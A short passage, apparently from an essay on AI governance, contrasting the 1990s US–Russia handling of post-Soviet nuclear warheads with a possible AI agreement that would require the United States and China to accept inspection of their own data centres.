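The politics also differ. In the 1990s the United States and Russia agreed on where the warheads should go and pressured three weaker states, while keeping their own arsenals. An AI agreement would require the United States and China to accept inspection of their own data centres, which is more than Washington and Moscow ever accepted for their warhead stockpiles.
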